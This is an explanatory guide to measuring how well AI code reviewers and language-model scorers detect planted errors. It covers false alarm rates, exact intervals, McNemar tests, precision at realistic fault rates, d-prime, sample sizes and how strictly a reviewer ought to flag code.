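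A set of planted errors makes this easier because the programs are usually small and the evaluator has already tested them. When an extra finding claims wrong behaviour, the evaluator can run the code on the input the reviewer gave. If that confirms a bug, the item needs repair, just as a faulty clean control does. The finding doesn't count as a detection, because the planted error is the only one that every reviewer had the same chance to find. Style remarks affect neither rate unless the reviewer flagged the code because of them.

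False claims are worth counting separately. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half claimed a logic error, often without a checkable example. Another 14% relied on requirements that were not in the problem statement.

If a reviewer offers corrected code, the evaluator can use it to check the reviewer's claim. Jin and Chen ran the original and the supposed correction on the same inputs. They overturned the rejection if both versions passed the tests and gave the same outputs, because the correction had then fixed nothing, or if the original passed and the correction failed. This reduced the average false alarm rate on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, though the models missed slightly more faulty programs. Much of the improvement was bound to happen, because the check used the same tests that had determined which programs counted as correct. That would seriously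 weaken a claim about how well reviewers perform in practice, but an evaluator who already has trustworthy tests can score complaints this way with little extra work.

### Testing the scorer

With hundreds of reviews to score, most evaluators will use a language model to sort the findings. That model can make the same mistakes as the reviewers, so it needs to be tested too. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes such a test in a study of eight programs with planted defects.

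An earlier round of scoring by hand had recorded six claims in four empty reviews, so Kwon tested the new scorer, a language model that read the code and classified each claim about it as true or false. Kwon mixed 206 fabricated claims in with the real ones, and the scorer rejected all of them.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the fabrications mentioned names that didn't appear in the code, so the scorer could reject them without understanding anything. Kwon had designed them at three levels of difficulty, and the scorer made no mistakes at any level. The fabrications' labels also contained the word "SEED", which a model could have taken as a hint. Kwon repeated part of the test with meaningless labels in random order, and the scorer still rejected all 12 fabricated claims and accepted all 35 real ones.

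For a harder test, Kwon took claims that the scorer had accepted and changed one detail in each to make it false. The altered claims pointed to the wrong place in the code, gave a wrong number, or described the correct version of the program as the faulty one. The scorer rejected all 12 altered claims, accepted 11 of 12 unaltered ones, and gave no decision on the other. Kwon had discarded the first version of this test because the labels and order of the claims revealed the answers. An evaluator can make the same mistake with the test items.

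Six of the altered claims said that the code was right, so the scorer might have rejected them simply for not describing a problem. Only the other six required it to read the code. It judged all six correctly, which is encouraging, but six claims are far too few to rule out frequent errors. The unaltered claims were drawn from ones the scorer had already accepted, so accepting 11 of them again shows that it was consistent but is little evidence of how often it would reject true claims in general.

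Kwon used a separate program that searched each review for keywords to decide whether it had found the planted defect. Keywords chosen after reading the reviews could favour one reviewer, so Kwon chose them again using only the differences between the faulty files and their clean versions. All 72 verdicts stayed the same, although one of the eight reviewed programs had no clean version to compare. Kwon also searched for each reviewed program's keywords in reviews of the other seven, where they should never match, and found matches in 4 of 56 combinations.

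An evaluator can build a similar test from any planted error. For the leap-year program, the scorer should count "the last divisor should be 400" as a detection, but not "the second divisor should be 400". It should count no detections in an empty review, a review of a different program or a review of the clean control that makes only false claims. It should also recognise the true finding in several wordings, because a scorer that rejects everything would pass all the other tests. Kwon estimates that a scorer that makes no mistakes on twelve altered claims could still have an error rate of about 25%. With no mistakes on sixty, that figure would fall to about 5%.

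## Calculating the results and how far they can be trusted

Suppose an evaluator has built 100 matched sets, each from a different problem, and a reviewer gives one verdict on every version. The evaluator has checked that the correct versions are correct, and counts a flag as a detection only if it names the planted error. These results are invented:

| Kind of item | Flagged | What the rate measures | 95% interval |
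|---|---|---|---|
| Single-error items | 90 of 100 | Detection | 82% to 95% |
| Clean controls | 12 of 100 | False alarms on ordinary code | 6% to 20% |
| Alternate implementations | 30 of 100 | False alarms on unusual code | 21% to 40% |

Each interval is the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, if the 100 problems are a random sample of those the evaluator cares about. Mahmud calculated the same type of exact interval for the hardware modules.

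The reviewer flags 90% of programs with a planted error, 30% of unusual but correct programs, and 12% of clean programs. Compared with the rate for clean programs, the rate is 78 percentage points higher for programs with a planted error and 18 points higher for unusual ones. Pooling the clean and unusual programs would give a false alarm rate of 21%, which is not accurate for either kind and would change if the set contained more or fewer unusual programs.

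### Testing the 18-point excess

Because the items come in matched sets, the evaluator can compare the two verdicts within each set:

| | Flags the alternate | Passes the alternate |
|---|---|---|
| Flags the clean control | 9 sets | 3 sets |
| Passes the clean control | 21 sets | 67 sets |

In 76 sets the verdicts agree, so those sets give no reason to think the reviewer treats the two forms differently. In the other 24, the reviewer flagged only the alternate 21 times and only the clean control three times. If the form of the code made no difference, each of these 24 sets would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 3, in either direction, is

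```
2 × (1 + 24 + 276 + 2,024) / 2^24 = 0.0003
```

In this calculation, which is the exact McNemar test, the numbers in brackets count the ways in which none, one, two or three of the 24 sets could go against the majority. A result this uneven would be very unlikely by chance. The 95% interval for the excess runs from about 9 to 27 points.

The test also allows for a reviewer whose verdicts sometimes change at random, because such changes would go in both directions. Crupi and colleagues couldn't use it this way on their rewritten functions, because their selection let verdicts change in only one direction.

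### Why precision falls in practice

On the single-error items and clean controls together, the reviewer raises 102 flags and 90 are right, so its precision is 88%. But half of those items are faulty only because the evaluator made them so. If 5% of the changes in a real project are faulty, then in 1,000 changes the reviewer would produce:

```
Faulty changes flagged:     50 × 0.90 =  45
Correct changes flagged:   950 × 0.12 = 114
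Precision:                 45 / (45 + 114) = 28%
```

Nearly three-quarters of the reviewer's flags are now wrong, although the reviewer hasn't changed. If a fifth of the correct changes are unusual, the reviewer wrongly flags 30% of those 190 changes and 12% of the other 760. That makes about 148 false alarms, and precision drops to 23%. This assumes that the reviewer catches errors in unusual code as often as in ordinary code. Testing that assumption requires items that are both unusual and wrong.

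A general formula shows where the drop comes from:

```
right flags     faulty changes     detection rate
------------ = ---------------- × ------------------
wrong flags     correct changes    false alarm rate
```

The first fraction on the right describes the project, and the second describes the reviewer. In the example they are 5/95 and 90/12, so the reviewer raises about 39 correct flags for every 100 wrong ones.

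| Share of changes that are faulty | Precision, all correct code ordinary | Precision, a fifth of correct code unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 85% |
| 20% | 65% | 59% |
| 5% | 28% | 23% |
| 1% | 7% | 6% |

*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check whether citations are real, found the same effect. If 2% of citations were false, GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flagged would be genuine. The benchmark's ranking of the tools by precision stays the same at any share of false citations, because changing that share multiplies every tool's ratio of right to wrong flags by the same amount. This assumes that the two error rates stay the same outside the benchmark. They may not for code, since planted errors can be easier or harder to catch than real ones.

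At the other extreme, every function tested in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) was vulnerable, so precision was bound to be 100%, as the paper acknowledges. Overall accuracy is just as misleading when few changes are faulty. In the example with 5% faulty changes and only ordinary correct code, the reviewer is right about 88% of changes, while a reviewer that flags nothing is right about 95%.

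Few teams know what share of their changes is faulty, because their records contain only the bugs that somebody found. An evaluator should therefore report precision for several plausible shares. Precision also depends on the false alarm rate, which the test only estimates. If the true rate on ordinary code were 6% instead of the measured 12%, precision at a 5% fault rate would be about 44%, and if it were 20%, precision would be 19%.

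Another option is to run the reviewer on real projects and check a sample of its flags. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) did this with 6,442 reports from several tools, taking up to 300 per tool and project and using Codex to judge them. It found that a large share of the language-model tools' reports were wrong. This method doesn't require an estimate of the fault rate, but it can't show how many vulnerabilities a tool missed, and its results depend on how accurate the judge is.

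### One reviewer at several operating points

Dong's study of general-purpose code shows that a reviewer's detection rate can change a lot without the reviewer getting much better at telling correct code from faulty code. A small Claude model wrote two solutions to each of 540 short Python problems. Dong classed 110 solutions as faulty because they passed the tests the model had seen but failed a larger hidden set. The 150 correct solutions passed both sets.

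GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs in a single reading, and 30.0% when Dong counted a blocking objection in any of eight readings. This increase doesn't necessarily mean better detection, because any reviewer whose verdicts vary will flag more programs over more readings. One that flagged a random 10% of all programs in each reading would flag 57% of them at least once in eight readings. Terra's false alarm rate also rose, from about 4.5% to 16.0%.

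| Reviewer and procedure | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | about 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% |
| Three models, 20 readings in total | 48.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings, told to look for what the visible tests miss | 60.9% | 36.7% |

The last two procedures have nearly the same false alarm rate, so comparing their detection rates is fair. Adding one sentence to Terra's instructions seems to have achieved more than pooling three models, although both detection rates are uncertain by about 12 points either way.

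GPT-6 Astra appears to do better than eight readings by Terra on both detection and false alarms, but Dong's direct comparisons don't establish both advantages at once. When each model had four readings, Astra detected more errors, with no clear difference in false alarms. Compared with all eight of Terra's readings, Astra raised fewer false alarms, with no clear difference in detection.

Whether Terra or Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected more errors depended on whether Dong counted all findings or only blocking ones, but in both cases the model that detected more also raised more false alarms. None of the four rules Dong tried gave Claude a false alarm rate between 3.3% and 34.0%, so its detection rate couldn't be compared with Terra's at a false alarm rate of 16.0%. The study therefore can't show which model is better.

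### Separating ability from strictness

Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, offers a way to compare reviewers at different operating points. It treats each program as giving the reviewer some amount of evidence of a fault, and assumes that the reviewer flags the program when the evidence passes a threshold. Faulty programs give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. *D-prime* is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and the *criterion* is the position of the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

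```
d-prime   = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)
criterion = −½ × (z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate))
```

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A reviewer that flags faulty and correct code equally often has a d-prime of 0. A negative criterion means that the reviewer flags code readily.

For the invented reviewer on ordinary code, *z*(90%) is 1.282 and *z*(12%) is −1.175, so d-prime is 2.46. Terra's d-prime was about 0.45 after one reading and 0.47 after eight. Rereading the code made Terra more likely to object, but hardly any better at distinguishing the two groups.

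The evaluator can also use d-prime to interpret the 18-point excess on alternates. Suppose the evaluator adds 100 programs that are both unusual and wrong. If the reviewer flags 97 of them, its d-prime on unusual code is about the same as on ordinary code. It is then just more likely to flag unusual programs, whether they are right or wrong, and a different threshold may be enough to correct this. If it flags 90, d-prime falls to 1.81, which means the reviewer is worse at telling correct unusual programs from wrong ones and needs to get better at analysing code.

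In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used d-prime to study five AI overseers that checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Sometimes the overseers also saw an account of how another AI system had supposedly verified its choice. When that account was detailed, overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70% and false alarms rose from 39% to 60%. D-prime rose from 2.42 to 2.66, so the researchers concluded that the overseers had become more suspicious, not less able.

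That conclusion is reasonable, but the d-prime figures depend on very few missed errors. The overseers missed about four of 285 bad recommendations without the account and none with it. A detection rate of 100% would make d-prime infinite, so researchers adjust the rate, usually by adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of items, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026). With this adjustment, a single missed error with the account would have lowered d-prime from 2.66 to about 2.3. If a reviewer catches every planted error, the evaluator needs to plant harder ones for d-prime to be informative.

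The formula also assumes that the evidence for faulty and correct programs follows bell curves of equal width, and one operating point isn't enough to test that. If the assumption holds, d-prime should stay about the same when a reviewer only becomes stricter. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's results in Dong's study give a d-prime of 0.04 when only blocking findings count and 0.64 when all findings do. The first figure is very uncertain because Claude blocked only four faulty and five correct programs. The difference may also mean that its severity labels weren't a stricter version of the same judgment. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) uses signal detection theory to measure performance and doesn't claim that language models weigh evidence this way.

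It is better to measure several operating points and plot them. Asking the reviewer for a confidence score with each verdict can provide these points in one run, but only if its confidence tends to be higher when it is correct. In Chen and colleagues' study, one model's average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Raising the required confidence would have removed few of its false alarms.

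### How many programs are enough

A reviewer that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a substantial false alarm rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no alarms on *n* independent clean items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a perfect score on 30 clean items could still come from a reviewer with a false alarm rate of about 10%. Ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 clean items with no alarms.

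Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many items. If the invented reviewer had flagged 48 of 400 clean controls instead of 12 of 100, the interval would be about 9% to 16% instead of 6% to 20%.

Running the reviewer again on the same programs is cheaper than making new ones, but much less informative. Suppose the correlation between two verdicts on the same program is 0.9, where 1 would mean that they always match. The number of independent verdicts that five runs on 100 programs are worth is then

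```
(100 × 5) / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.9) = about 109
```

The 400 extra verdicts add about as much information on the overall rate as nine new programs would. Mahmud's models gave the same verdict all five times on more than 90% of items, so a correlation this high is realistic. Repeated runs show how consistent a reviewer is, but the evaluator shouldn't count them as a larger sample.

Several programs written for the same problem aren't fully independent either. Dong's 110 faulty programs came from only 56 problems. Dong allowed for this with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws a random selection of whole problems, some more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the result each time. This gave an interval of 20% to 41% for the detection rate of 30.0%. This complication doesn't arise in the invented example because each matched set comes from a different problem.

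### Three reviews of one program are not three programs

Kwon's study shows how much this can change a conclusion. Kwon planted errors in eight programs and ran each version of a review system three times on every program. A version that reviewed the code twice found the planted error in 22 of 24 runs, and a version that reviewed it once did so in 14 of 24. Treating all the runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. (A p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two versions were equally good.)

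The results for each program look less convincing:

| Program | One review: runs that found the error | Two reviews: runs that found the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 7 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The two-review version did better on five programs and equally well on three. If neither version were better, the chance that all five differences would favour the same one would be 2/2⁵, or 0.0625. Kwon also compared another two-review version, which found the error in 18 of 24 runs, with a rival tool, which found it in 9 of 24. The p-value for this second comparison rose from 0.019 to 0.109 when Kwon counted programs instead of runs. Neither comparison then had a p-value below 0.05, and Kwon withdrew the claim that the system had outperformed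 the alternatives.

Dong found a similar issue in a smaller experiment. Clarifying the specification helped a reviewer diagnose nine errors that it had missed, but the nine programs came from only five problems. Counting each program separately gave a p-value of 0.0039, while counting each problem once gave 0.0625.

These corrected results don't show that the second review was useless. With eight programs, a test that simply counts wins and losses can give a p-value below 0.05 only if at least six programs differ. Kwon calculated how many programs a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage, assuming that the better version never does worse. If it does better on 60% of programs, the study would need 12, and if it does better on 30%, it would need 25. Results can also vary by chance. Kwon ran two sets of first reviews with identical prompts, and one found the error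 in 15 of 24 runs while the other found it in 20.

When an evaluator makes many comparisons, one can also look convincing by luck. Kwon made four, and a standard correction for that number raised even the p-value of 0.017 to 0.068. An evaluator who compares several reviewers on several kinds of error should choose the main comparison beforehand and report all the others.

### How readily a reviewer should flag code

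Even an evaluator who knows a reviewer's abilities exactly has to decide how strict it should be. Under the signal detection model, the invented reviewer could keep its d-prime of 2.46 and raise far fewer false alarms by requiring more evidence before it flags code. These are the results for 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, if all the correct code is ordinary:

| | Flags readily | Requires more evidence |
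|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 66% |
| False alarm rate | 12% | 2% |
| Errors caught | 45 | 33 |
| Errors missed | 5 | 17 |
| False alarms | 114 | 19 |
| Precision | 28% | 63% |

Trębacz and colleagues chose the stricter kind of setting for OpenAI's reviewer. They argue that developers bypass a noisy tool, so they accepted somewhat lower detection in return for fewer false alarms. In their view, a comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

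```
P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm
```

Suppose checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. At 28% precision, flags are worthwhile on average if each error caught saves at least 49 minutes. But this average overstates the benefit of flagging more readily. The reviewer catches 12 more errors than at the stricter setting and raises 95 more false alarms, so only about 11% of the additional flags are right. Those flags are worthwhile only if each error caught saves at least about two hours.

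Other people worry more about the findings that a strict reviewer holds back. Kwon quotes the instructions of a production code-review tool, according to which a wrong comment wastes a few seconds of attention, while removing a correct one "silently destroys a real finding". Kwon adds that a system can raise its precision by discarding doubtful findings, but a report on the remaining findings doesn't show how many of the discarded ones were real errors.

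The disagreement depends partly on how quickly developers start ignoring flags. If they read every flag from the strict setting but ignored 27% of both correct and incorrect flags from the setting that flags more readily, they would catch 33 errors with either setting. If they ignored fewer, they would catch more errors with the second setting, but would also get many more false alarms.

Neither side has measured this. OpenAI reports that more than 80% of reactions to its reviewer's comments were positive, but that reviewer was tuned to be selective, so the figure doesn't show how developers would respond to a noisier one. Kwon's evidence of lost findings is one case, which Kwon calls an anecdote, where requiring two models to agree cut the findings from eight to six.

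The estimate of a few seconds is too low for some comments. Trębacz said in a talk that she had several times thought a comment on her code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. This supports OpenAI's concern about how long checking takes. It also shows that a developer can miss a real problem the reviewer reported by dismissing the comment too quickly.

The right setting also depends on who has to deal with the false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues favour catching as many errors as possible when automated checks grade a model's code during training, because no developer has to read each complaint. The share of faulty work matters too. Assuming that half of the recommendations were faulty, Chen and colleagues calculated that the detailed accounts in their study would be worth including only if a missed error did about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If only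 5% were faulty and the rates stayed the same, a missed error would have to do about 285 times as much harm.

A team that chooses a strict setting can still estimate how many real findings it is losing. If the tool saves the findings it suppresses, somebody can check a random sample of them.

### What to report

A report on a reviewer should state:

- the number of problems, programs and runs, and which of these the intervals treat as independent
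- the detection rate and the two false alarm rates separately, with counts and intervals
- how many matched sets had different verdicts on the clean control and the alternate, and in which direction
- the model version, the exact instructions, the number of readings and the rule for counting a flag
- where the errors came from, and how the evaluator checked the correct programs
- all the comparisons the evaluator tested, including those that showed no difference
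- precision for several plausible shares of faulty changes
- how many findings the system discarded, and how many of a checked sample were real
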